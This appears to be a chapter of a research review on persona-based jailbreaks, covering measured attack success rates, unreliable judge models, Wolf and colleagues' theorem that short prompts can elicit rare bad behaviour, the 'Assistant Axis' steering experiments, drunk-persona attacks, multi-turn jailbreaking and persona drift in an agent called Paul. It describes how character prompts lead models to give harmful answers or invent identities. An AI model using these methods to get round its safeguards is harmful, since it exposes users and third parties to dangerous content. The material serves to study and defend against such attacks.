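OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both on a fixed set of prompts and against attackers that adapt over several turns. Other AI models wrote the fixed prompts, and the card divides the results by subject (biology, violence and cybersecurity) rather than by type of attack. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports a refusal rate on its cybersecurity jailbreaks of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these jailbreaks may well involve characters, but OpenAI gives no separate rate for them. The card's fixed prompts also favour the newer model, because OpenAI designed them to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half of these prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training, to test whether the improvement extends beyond familiar attacks.

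### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

In Franco's data, the success rate depends heavily on how many of the five judges must call a reply harmful. For the same set of replies from Opus 4.8 to the persuasion and search attacks, the rate is 10.39% if one vote is enough, 5.76% under Franco's four-vote rule and 1.37% if all five must agree. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, called 20% of the disputed replies harmful, while the other four each called between 58% and 67% of them harmful. The rule can also change how the models rank. Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough, but stronger under the stricter rules.

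Cruder ways of measuring success are less accurate. Some researchers search replies for stock phrases of refusal and count a success when they find none. Nguyen and colleagues used this method on attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, and found an average success rate of 96.0%. The rate was 2.7% when a judge model scored the attacks using the instructions from StrongREJECT, a 2024 jailbreak benchmark. The personas of Zhang and colleagues nearly eliminated refusals, so they would have looked almost perfectly successful under the phrase-search method.

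Judge models also miss harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three general-purpose chat models as judges and found that their recall, the share of harmful replies they caught, ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. GPT-4's recall of 0.66 in the 2023 test is slightly above that range. In the same paper, adding harmless framing around harmful text, without changing the text itself, reversed the judges' verdicts at least 57% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the front was often enough.

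That weakness matters for personas because their replies often include framing. A judge that puts too much weight on the opening could label one of DAN's double answers safe, though nobody seems to have tested judges on persona replies. Franco found the same pattern in current models without a DAN persona. In a hand-read sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed failures, about a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational tone, then supplied the requested content anyway.

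A villainous voice could also mislead a judge in the other direction, into counting a failed attack as a success. If a character boasts of its crimes but explains nothing, a judge that checks only for harmful content may well count the reply as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes splitting that verdict into several simpler tasks to avoid false successes, even though the method will miss some real ones. It also concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Its experiments used small models and single replies, so they don't settle how to score a long conversation with a persona.

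Even a judge that made no mistakes would not measure how much an answer helps. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real harm depends partly on whether an ordinary web search would have found the same information, which their test did not examine. Harm also depends on how competent the answer is, and jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks of various kinds on five benchmarks. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, with its longest thinking time, lost 7.7%. If persona attacks follow the same pattern, they will succeed less often on stronger models, but the answers they do get will be nearly as good as the Assistant's own.

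## What changes inside the model when it takes on another character?

A persona prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the difference between the Assistant's refusal and a villain's answer must come from what the model computes from the changed text. In 2023, researchers mostly worked from the model's behaviour, using the prompts that succeeded to infer how training could have left it vulnerable. Since then, some have measured activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, and altered them to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

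### Training goals that conflict

Developers train a chat model to predict text well, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict by making a refusal a poor answer in every respect except safety. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this "competing objectives" in *Jailbroken*, and DAN is one of their examples. The DAN prompt contained many instructions for playing DAN, so a refusal would disobey them. It also had the model write under DAN's name, as in a script, and a polite refusal is an unlikely next line for that character.

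Researchers tested attack prompts by changing one element at a time. One of their own attacks controlled how GPT-4's reply began. The model gave harmful information after one opening, but not when the researchers replaced it with a plain greeting.

Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A base model learns from far more varied text than safety training can cover, so the model can follow instructions in some forms that it never learned to refuse. Their clearest example is a request written in a computer encoding. Playing an unfamiliar kind of character might work the same way.

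The two explanations predict different things about progress. If safety training missed a character, that character should stop working once developers train on it, as DAN largely has. If the goals conflict, making models larger won't remove the conflict, and new prompts should keep exploiting it. The very low success rates that Franco found for ready-made disguises on Anthropic's 2026 models don't settle this, because developers have also spent years training against known jailbreaks.

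*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pair of ideas a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons safeguards fail are still "insufficiently understood". A conflict between instructions and safety can't explain persona attacks on its own. When Collu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo only a character's name, a villain's name drew far more answers than "James Smith" did. The instruction to play someone was the same in both cases, so the difference must depend on who the character is.

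### An improviser with a large repertoire

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character from the start of a conversation. The developer's opening text describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues as that character plausibly would. Whatever the user adds extends or overwrites this description. The model fills in the rest of the character from the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training text. Shanahan et al. use this account to explain the version of Microsoft's Bing that threatened users and professed love for them in February 2023, since rejected lovers and rogue computers are both familiar characters in fiction.

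Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because the actor knows the part in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of an object usually hasn't settled on one and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think of characters in the same way. At any point many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

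On this account, a short prompt can produce a detailed character, and the details can vary from run to run. Copilot's SupremacyAGI fits this account, and so does the villain's name, which carries expectations about conduct. The account also implies that a jailbreak doesn't uncover the model's true self. Shanahan and colleagues argue that there is no such self and that the model is role-playing "all the way down".

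The role-play description fits almost any output too easily, because one can always say that the model was playing someone who would write it. Shanahan and colleagues offer role-play as a useful way of talking and take no position on whether anything inside the model corresponds to a character. They also focus on base models, whereas persona attacks target models that developers have trained to keep to one character.

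### How a few sentences can outweigh training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn the idea of many possible characters into mathematics. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text, P₊, and an ill-behaved one, P₋:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. Safety training can make α tiny, but a prompt changes the weights. If the prompt contains text that the ill-behaved source is much more likely to write than other sources are, that text is evidence that the ill-behaved source is writing.

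Suppose the ill-behaved source starts with a weight α of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 20 times more likely under that source than under the well-behaved one. After four sentences, the odds of the ill-behaved source are 160,000 to 1,000,000, which gives it a weight of about 14%. Its weight is 76% after five sentences and over 98% after six. If further training cut α to one in a billion, an attacker would need only two or three more sentences.

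Their main theorem makes this general. It guarantees that some prompt will bring the model's expected behaviour to within a small margin ε of the ill-behaved source's, and that this prompt needs a length, in sentences, of at most

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β measures how strongly an average sentence favours the ill-behaved source. In the example, β is about 3, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives just under six sentences. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds little to the length.

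The result is often summarised as saying that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model still has some probability of showing, which leaves out several of the theorem's assumptions. The ill-behaved source must keep behaving badly on average whatever text comes before, and the two sources must stay distinguishable however long the prompt grows. Both assumptions are plausible for a trait such as rudeness, but less obviously true of a villain who might repent halfway through the story, or of a request that every character in the model's repertoire would refuse. The theorem also assumes that each sentence has a true score for behaviour, and it covers only the model's next sentence. It doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks bad replies, although a related result shows that choosing the best of several replies lengthens the required prompt only slightly.

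Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved source from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable as a stand-in and fed its sentences to the original. After about three sentences, the original began to produce disagreeable statements, although it still tried to avoid them in some replies. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. This shows that the mechanism can operate in a real model, but the experiment tested only an unpleasant personality, not dangerous requests. An attacker without such a stand-in would have to find the right sentences some other way.

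In the same experiments, the estimated β was about five times larger in the chat model than in its base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer while also setting it apart more sharply, which would make it easier for a prompt to select.

### Building the Assistant Axis

None of this work shows whether a model keeps track of the character it is playing. Lu and colleagues looked for evidence in the activations of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they had used to retest persona attacks. They needed models whose internals anyone can inspect, so they tested no frontier models. They also ran none of the three as a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Their results may not apply to the products most people use.

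The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. They paired every prompt with every question, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They also collected the default Assistant's replies to the same questions, either with no system prompt or with one that told the model to be itself.

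A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, then sorted the replies by how fully each one took on the role. A model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. Lu and colleagues took the lists from a middle layer and averaged them over all the tokens in a role's replies, which gave one average list for the pirate and another for the librarian. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes most of what is particular to any one question and leaves what the role's replies have in common.

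The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the main differences in a large set of measurements. If a tailor measured hundreds of customers in twenty places, the analysis would show that most of the variation was in overall size, with a second, smaller difference between stout and slim. Here, it treats each role as a point and finds the line along which the points are most spread out, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Between 4 and 19 such lines, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the differences between roles.

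In all three models, the main line ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end of this line, but somewhere in the middle of the next nine. The largest difference between characters was therefore roughly how much each one resembled the Assistant, although the procedure was not designed to find this.

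Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for all fully played roles. For example, suppose activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, and the Assistant's average was (5, 4). If three fully played roles averaged (1, 3), (0, 1) and (2, −1), their overall average would be (1, 1). Subtracting this from the Assistant's average gives (4, 3), which points from the roles towards the Assistant. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.8, 0.6).

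Multiplying a new reply's activations by the matching numbers in that direction and adding the results gives the reply's position on the axis, called its projection. A reply with activations (3, 2) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. The Assistant's average scores 6.4 and the roles' average 1.4, so the reply is a little less than halfway from the roles to the Assistant.

Played roles score lower than the Assistant on average because the researchers built the axis that way. The axis also closely matches the main line from the principal component analysis, which is more informative because that line came from the roles alone. Some evidence suggests that the axis existed before the model was trained to be the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues had Gemma's base model process the same replies, its main line was nearly identical to the chat model's. Part of this match could come from the shared text,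 since the chat model had written the replies. But pushing base models along the axis also changed what they wrote. When completing a sentence about their job, they described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. This agrees with the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines a character already available in the base model.

### Pushing a model along the axis

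If a model's position on the axis affects its behavior, changing that position should change its behavior. Lu and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen amount of a direction to the model's activations as it writes. In the small example, adding two units of the axis moves the reply's position from 3.6 to 5.6 without changing the prompt.

The researchers first steered three models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, away from the Assistant. They chose 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, in which models normally still call themselves an AI, and asked questions such as "Where did you come from?" When Qwen played an economist without steering, it replied that a team at Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. As a steered debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience. Qwen was the most likely of the three to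 invent a human life. Llama's new characters were about evenly split between human and nonhuman, and Gemma rarely claimed to be a person.

When pushed harder, the models tended to write mystical, theatrical prose. This resembles the style of the spiritual personas that Adele Lopez described in 2025, but Lu and colleagues did not test the prompts that her subjects shared.

They also steered the models towards the Assistant during persona attacks taken from Shah and colleagues. Harmful replies became much less common, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model gave harmless advice instead. For example, they prompted Llama to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. It suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to the regulator with it. Steering away from the Assistant made the attacks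 only slightly more successful, perhaps because most of them already worked.

This is the best evidence that the axis affects the model's answers as well as reflecting which character it is playing, because the researchers changed only the activations and the answers changed too. Activation capping, a safeguard that keeps activations from falling below the Assistant's usual range, relies on the same effect. The result doesn't show that persona prompts work only through this axis, since steering could counteract an attack that worked in another way.

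### Angels and demons

Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts later harm. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns for Qwen 3 32B, and measured where each first reply fell on the axis. They then continued every conversation with each of 440 harmful questions and used a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, to label the roughly 1.2 million second replies.

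The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, a range the paper doesn't explain. Distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between opening turns. First replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, but those far from it sometimes were.

The role prompt was still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so it could have caused both the distance and the harm. The correlation alone doesn't show that one leads to the other, but the steering results make a causal link more likely. The 2,750 openings are also weaker evidence than that many separate tests would be, since ten openings with the same role are hardly independent.

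The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant but differ in how harmful they are. In the small example, an angel at (0, 4) and a demon at (3, 0) both score 2.4 on the axis, although the two points are far apart. This happens because a projection keeps only one measurement of each point. The axis can therefore show that the model has moved away from the Assistant, but not what sort of character it has moved to.

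Researchers can also measure a particular trait if they have a direction for it in the model's activations, called a persona vector. The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025) by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues borrowed it for part of their study. To find the vector for rudeness, a researcher has the model answer the same questions under instructions to be rude and under instructions to be polite, then subtracts the average activations of the polite answers from those of the rude ones. According to Lu and colleagues, Chen's team used these vectors to monitor and steer traits such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree) and to detect how further training changed a model's character.

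In the small example, the direction (0.6, −0.8) runs from the angel to the demon. The angel scores −3.2 on it and the demon 1.8, so it separates two characters that score the same on the axis. A vector for malice might do the same in a real model, and combining it with the axis should then predict harm better than the axis alone. Lu and colleagues built vectors for 240 traits, but their two-turn test used only the axis.

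### Models that write as if drunk

A character can weaken a model's safeguards without being a villain. Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026), in *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, made five older models write like drunk people and then gave them the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a standard test set. They tried three methods. One installed the persona through text alone, with a prompt that asked the model to act drunk. The other two changed the model's weights, either by training it on about 57,000 drunken messages from the internet or by rewarding it for output that resembled them.

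With the prompt, GPT-4 complied with 21% of the requests, GPT-3.5 with 45% and Llama 2 7B with 31%, as judged by Llama 3 70B. *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets* (Markovic, 2026) reports 90% for the small model Mistral 7B. A set of older handwritten persona prompts scored 0% on the first three models. Mismatched generalisation would predict this if developers had trained these models against familiar rule-breaking characters but had not considered drunk ones.

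One comparison prompt asked for someone sober but uninhibited, and another asked for normal answers full of spelling mistakes. Neither generally worked as well as the prompt for a drunk character. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the combination of garbled style and loosened behaviour.

Training on the drunken messages had a stronger effect, raising GPT-4's rate to 41%. Most of the messages were not abusive, and removing the abusive ones did not make the trained models safer. Training on ordinary dialogue with added typing errors had much less effect. The models seem to have learned something about the sort of person who writes such messages, not just their spelling. This supports the idea that models learn characters as bundles of traits, though here the character is in the weights, so it would outlast any conversation.

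Shetty and colleagues also tested whether models imitating drunk people keep secrets. They gave the models stories that each contained something told in confidence and asked whether it was acceptable to pass it on. Markovic reports that GPT-4 approved of telling in 6% of the stories normally, 54% when prompted to act drunk and 75% after training on drunken text. The 54% is hard to interpret because the prompt also asked for some erratic replies, and a model answering yes or no at random would approve half the time. Random answering is a less likely explanation for the 75%.

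Shetty and colleagues measured no activations, so their study doesn't show whether a model's activations move along the Assistant Axis when it writes drunken language. They suggest looking for an internal "drunk" direction as future work. They tested only single replies in English, and they claim to have studied drunken language, not that a model can be drunk.

### Does the character only switch off refusal?

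A simpler explanation is that the character hardly matters. Persona prompts may just suppress refusal, and the model then answers as it would answer anything else. Models seem to handle refusal partly through a separate direction in their activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which Lu and colleagues cite, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues changed whether models refused by removing that direction. Their edit involved no character, so perhaps a persona prompt does the same thing less directly.

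Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since their general-purpose personas nearly eliminated refusals but on their own barely raised the rate of harmful answers. But characters chosen to suit the request must do more than suppress refusal. Some of Shah and colleagues' mild test questions gave the model no reason to refuse, so a persona that produced a harmful answer to one of them must have changed the content. The steering experiment also suggests that these characters change content. Moving the model back towards the Assistant led the eco-extremist to recommend boycotts, whereas it should mainly have brought refusals back if the attacks had worked only by suppressing them.

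The comparison between the angel and the demon is less decisive. The demon role might produce more harmful answers because of the demon's character, or because the word "demon" suppresses refusal more strongly. To tell which, a researcher could hold the refusal direction at its normal level while the model plays each role, and ask both blunt and mild questions. If refusal explains the gap, the two roles should then give about equally harmful answers. If the demon role still gives more harmful answers to the mild questions, the difference comes from the character.

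## Why does the Assistant not return during the conversation, and what brings it back?

When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B a role, the role could still make the model's second reply harmful. In some much longer conversations, the Assistant returns without being asked to, while in others the character stays as firm as it was at the start. The outcome seems to depend on what is in the context and what the user asks next.

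### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose the cook never tells the pirate to stop, and he is still insulting her at the twentieth turn. One explanation is that her request for a pirate is still in the context, so the model in effect rereads it every time it writes. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how a model stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it processes. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the information itself. To write the next word, the model compares what it needs with all the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The word "pirate" in the first message can therefore influence every later reply directly.

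Alternatively, the pirate's own nineteen replies may keep him going, whether or not the original request is still there. This is the self-consistency explanation.

Alternatively, very little may carry over between turns, and the latest message may determine the character each time. The pirate would then persist only because the cook keeps sending messages that suit him, perhaps by insulting him back.

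All three explanations could be partly true. They differ in what should happen if someone removes the persona text or the user changes the subject:

| Explanation | Someone removes the persona text | The user changes the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | The Assistant returns at the next reply | The character stays |
| Self-consistency | The character stays while its old replies remain in the context | The character stays at first, then fades as plainer replies accumulate |
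| Latest message | Little changes if the user's messages still suit the character | The Assistant returns at the next reply |

### Harmful answers after a first attack

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, measured how often models give further harmful answers after an initial attack. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used four automated methods to attack 14 open models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. After each attack they asked ten unrelated harmful questions, each as the second turn of the conversation and without any disguise. Averaged over the models, 20% to 29% of these questions drew a harmful answer, depending on the attack method. For questions related to the original request, such as which details matter most in the second step of a plan, the averages were 53% to 65%. (The paper's text puts the related rate at around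 30% to 40%, but its table gives the higher figures.)

The comparison overstates this gap, which seems to support the latest-message explanation. Yang and colleagues asked the related questions only when the first attack had succeeded, but asked the unrelated ones whether or not it had. They also used a different judge for each kind of question. And a related question often depends on the earlier answer for its meaning. In one example, Llama 2 13B wrote an article claiming that the health effects of the herbicide Agent Orange were a hoax, then supplied more supposed evidence on request. The attack had not installed a character, and the model was just continuing the task it had started.

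Many of the harmful answers to unrelated questions came after a failed attack. In 9% to 11% of cases, on average, the first attack failed but the model still gave a harmful answer to the second question. If these percentages cover the same conversations as the 20% to 29%, as they appear to, such cases account for between a third and a half of the harmful answers to unrelated questions. Self-consistency can't explain them, because the model had given no earlier harmful reply to be consistent with. The failed attack's text may still have weakened the model's safeguards, or the model might have answered the plain question without any attack. The second explanation seems plausible for Zephyr, an open model that answered about two thirds or more of the unrelated questions whichever attack came first, while Llama 2 13B answered only 1% to 3%.

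Yang and colleagues also report a "gain", the share of questions that got no harmful answer when attacked directly but did get one as a second question. The gain averaged 9% to 12%, and they call it a free lunch for the attacker. But each question came up about ten times as a second question, and one harmful answer was enough to count. Part of the gain comes from repeated attempts, as in the persona runs by Collu and colleagues that tried each question 20 times. When Yang's team increased the number of second questions per attack from 10 to 200 on two models, the gain almost doubled. The extra attempts could have caused that increase even if the first attack had changed nothing.

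In conversations that ran to five turns, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to about 4% of unrelated questions at the second turn, but 78% at the third, 80% at the fourth and 67% at the fifth. The later rates apparently exclude conversations in which the model refused the second question, since Yang and colleagues describe them as what happens once a model has answered it. A model that has given two harmful answers usually gives a third. Self-consistency predicts this, but it would also happen if some attack texts worked very well on that model and kept working.

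It is uncertain how much of this applies to characters, because most of the attacks didn't use one. One adds a string of near-gibberish to the request, and two have another language model keep rewriting it. AutoDAN is the closest to a persona attack, since it starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and evolves them automatically. It had the highest average rate of harmful answers for both kinds of question, but only because of the weaker models. After AutoDAN, Claude 3 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 2.6% of unrelated questions, compared with about 11% after each of the other methods. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

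### Changing the model's own replies

A more direct way to test self-consistency is to alter or remove the model's earlier replies and change nothing else. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did this on ordinary tasks by changing one reply at a time and then replaying the user's recorded messages. The earlier replies affected later results, even after the researchers controlled for context length.

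*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that such effects are often small in real conversations. Models frequently did about as well with a shortened history as with the full one, and many follow-up messages contained enough information for the model to answer without the earlier turns. But when mathematics problems were spread over several turns, removing the model's earlier replies recovered some of the performance it had lost, probably because it had answered too early and the wrong answer then interfered with its later attempts.

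Neither study involved personas. But if characters work the same way, old replies should matter most when the new message depends on them. If the user writes "Go on", the model has only the earlier conversation to work from, but it can answer a complete question about tax returns without it.

In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited only the stored activations of a model's earlier replies, and the model then described itself differently in all ten answers. A model's replies can therefore carry forward information about who is speaking. The experiment doesn't show that the same mechanism would keep a model giving harmful help, since it tested only ten answers about identity.

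### What the latest message predicts

The main evidence for the latest-message explanation comes from conversations in which Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user. They turned each of about 15,000 user messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted a statistical model to predict from it where the next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis. Predictions based on the latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the replies' positions (R² of 0.53 to 0.77).

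The kinds of message at each end matched the pattern of drift in those conversations. Practical requests, such as how-to questions, kept the model close to the Assistant, while painful personal disclosures and demands to know what being an AI feels like moved it away. Requests for a particular literary voice also moved it away, even though the model generally stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about writing.

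The same messages predicted the change in position from the previous reply very poorly, with an R² of 0.10. We should expect a low figure if the latest-message explanation is right, because the change also depends on where the model was before. For example, if a how-to question always brings the model to 6 on the axis, the change is 0 when the previous reply was also at 6, and 4 when it was at 2. If each message instead moved the model a set distance from its previous position, changes would be easy to predict and positions would be hard.

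The regression still doesn't prove that earlier turns are unimportant. A person who confides something painful at turn nine was probably doing so at turn eight as well, so the latest message also reflects much of the earlier conversation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message depends on what came before. A stronger test would send the same message after very different histories and compare the replies. Their conversations also had no system prompt or installed persona, so they show how the default character moves when nothing in the context describes another one, unlike after a persona attack.

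### The insider-trading broker

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies does start with a persona attack, in which Qwen 3 32B plays a broker of insider-trading tips. The persona weakened after ordinary how-to questions. The model's position on the axis fell as it began to supply unethical information, then rose and fell depending on the question. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, because the model had to invent a life for him, and rose when the user asked how a hobby trader should research investments. The model answered every unethical question until the user asked for help getting a fake passport, which it refused half the time.

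Rereading alone can't explain this recovery, because the text that described the broker was in the context throughout. The latest-message explanation accounts for the rises and falls, but it explains the passport request less well. Asking for a forged document suits a shady broker, so it should have brought him back, but in half of the runs it did not. Self-consistency may help explain the refusals, because by then the transcript also contained several sensible answers that the Assistant could have written, and the model could stay consistent with those.

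The mathematics that Wolf and colleagues applied to prompts shows how ordinary questions could weaken a character without mentioning him. If the odds are 99 to 1 that the broker is speaking, and each plain, helpful answer is three times as likely to come from the Assistant as from him, then each such answer divides the broker's odds by three. After four of them, the odds are 99 to 81, or close to even. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

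This is only one conversation, and the passport question was new. The model might have refused it some of the time even when the broker's influence was strongest. To show how much the how-to questions had changed the model's behavior, Lu and colleagues would also have had to ask the passport question right after the attack.

### Assigned characters that fade, and some that do not

Researchers have more evidence on harmless personas, because companies want companions, tutors and game characters to stay in role. In this work, the return of the Assistant counts as a fault. Li and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from an assigned persona within eight rounds of talking with a copy of itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, over long dialogues, phrases typical of the character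 became rarer in replies and phrases typical of the same model with no persona became more common.

A popular hypothesis for this, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes to Li and colleagues, is attention decay. The persona description stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it makes up a smaller and smaller share of the context. If a model weighted every token equally, a 300-token description would get half of the weight in a 600-token context and 3% in a 10,000-token context. Real models weight tokens very unevenly, so the decline may not be that steep. This is a version of the rereading explanation in which each rereading has slightly less effect than the one before.

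Length can't be the only cause, though. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that user messages could shift a persona whose system prompt was still in place, whereas unrelated filler text barely changed it. Larger models don't necessarily hold a character better, either. According to *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Choi and colleagues (2024) found that larger models may be less stable than smaller ones.

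Restating the persona seems to help a good deal. Lin and colleagues built a system that gives the model a rewritten summary of its character every ten turns. Over 100 turns with eight fictional roles, a judge model scored faithfulness to the character at 4.48 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for a fixed persona prompt. But the system also drops most of the old conversation at each refresh, so the improvement could come from the new description, from having less competing text, or both. In a separate test, seven agents played the deception game Werewolf for 100 turns. Refreshing kept the personas closer to their intended traits on three of four models, but left them slightly further away on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

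Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, report much steadier characters. They had six recent models act out the rest of 40 stories, with each character's description supplied at every step. At five points in each story, they interviewed the characters in separate copies of the context so that the questions could not affect the plot. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical character showed no decline. But between 17% and 34% of characters, depending on the model, failed the study's full check that the persona was present.

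They also ran the stories on GPT-5.5 without persona descriptions. The model at first worked out who each character was from the setting and earlier scenes, but its answers matched the omitted descriptions less and less as the story went on. A transcript can evidently suggest a character for a while without any persona text. This doesn't quite test the effect of removing the descriptions, because the model never had them.

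### An agent called Paul

A software fault led to a proper removal test. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked with its user over Discord. The software also sent the agent scheduled messages, called heartbeats, that prompted it to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent replied as if Paul were someone else and claimed it couldn't send messages on Discord. When the user pointed out that its messages were arriving there, it went back to talking normally.

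The failure occurred because the software supplied Paul's description in the system prompt when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. In one check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second, while the conversation history stayed complete. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats gradually displaced the persona. He rebuilt the conversation with the same version of the model, and also replayed the original word for word. With the description in the system prompt at every turn, the failure never occurred in 46 attempts.

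This let him separate the conversation from the anchor, the text that software resupplies every turn to keep a persona in place. He ran sessions with and without the anchor, put 1 to 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting, and counted three kinds of failure: sending the human the standard acknowledgement meant for heartbeats, failing to recognise that the agent was on Discord, and treating Paul as another person. Follow-up experiments changed what came before the greeting or restored the anchor.

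| Paul's description | Before the greeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied at every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Supplied at the start only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| Supplied at the start only | Human conversation with plenty of detail about Paul | In 0 of 20 sessions did the agent visibly treat Paul as someone else |
| Missing, then restored for the greeting | Heartbeats | The agent recovered in 10 of 10 sessions |

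Rereading explains the first two rows well, but it can't explain the third on its own, because the description was missing there too and Paul still seemed to persist. Self-consistency fits better, since a human conversation full of detail about Paul gives the model plenty to be consistent with, while a heartbeat and its routine acknowledgement give it almost nothing. The heartbeat is also an automated message, which may lead the model to reply as a machine. Fraile Navarro notes that his experiment can't separate the effect of automation from that of the lack of personal content.

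More heartbeats did not cause more failures, as they should have if heartbeats wore the persona down gradually. All ten sessions failed after a single heartbeat, ten failed after 3, seven after 7 and ten after 15. Only the form of the failure changed. Half of the agents sent only the standard acknowledgement after one heartbeat, but none did after fifteen, when they were more likely to explain that the message was meant for Paul.

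In five sessions he removed the anchor and then restored it within the same conversation. All five agents went from talking about Paul to talking as Paul, even though their previous reply, still in the context, had treated him as a third party. When the system prompt and the model's latest reply conflicted over who was speaking, the model followed the system prompt every time.

### Knowing about Paul and speaking as Paul

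A simple contradiction from the user seemed to solve the problem in the original incident, but when Fraile Navarro sent the same correction in all 37 failed sessions, it restored normal behaviour in only 13. Usually the agent treated the correction as part of somebody else's conversation. One agent replied that this was still between the user and Paul, and ended its reply with the heartbeat acknowledgement.

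The recoveries were also less complete than they looked. When asked "who am I talking to right now?" in further sessions, only 1 of 18 agents that were chatting normally again answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the anchor throughout. A typical recovered agent said it was Claude, sometimes adding that "Paul" was the bot's name. The anchored agents said they were Paul and mentioned the underlying model as a technical detail.

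These counts come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro developed after the coders disagreed about answers that named both Paul and Claude. The scheme he had fixed in advance gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. The difference is so large that the choice of scheme hardly affects the conclusion.

He calls this a difference between represented and enacted identity. A persona is represented if the model can still access information about it, and enacted if "I" refers to it. The recovered agents could still draw on everything in the conversation about Paul, but they spoke as Claude. He does not claim that either identity is conscious.

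An agent can also make this change without any outward sign. When the greeting didn't mention Paul's name, none of ten unanchored agents treated him as someone else, and the conversations looked healthy. But when asked directly, all ten said they were Claude. This weakens the table's result for human conversation, because it counts only visible failures and some of those 20 agents may have stopped being Paul without showing it.

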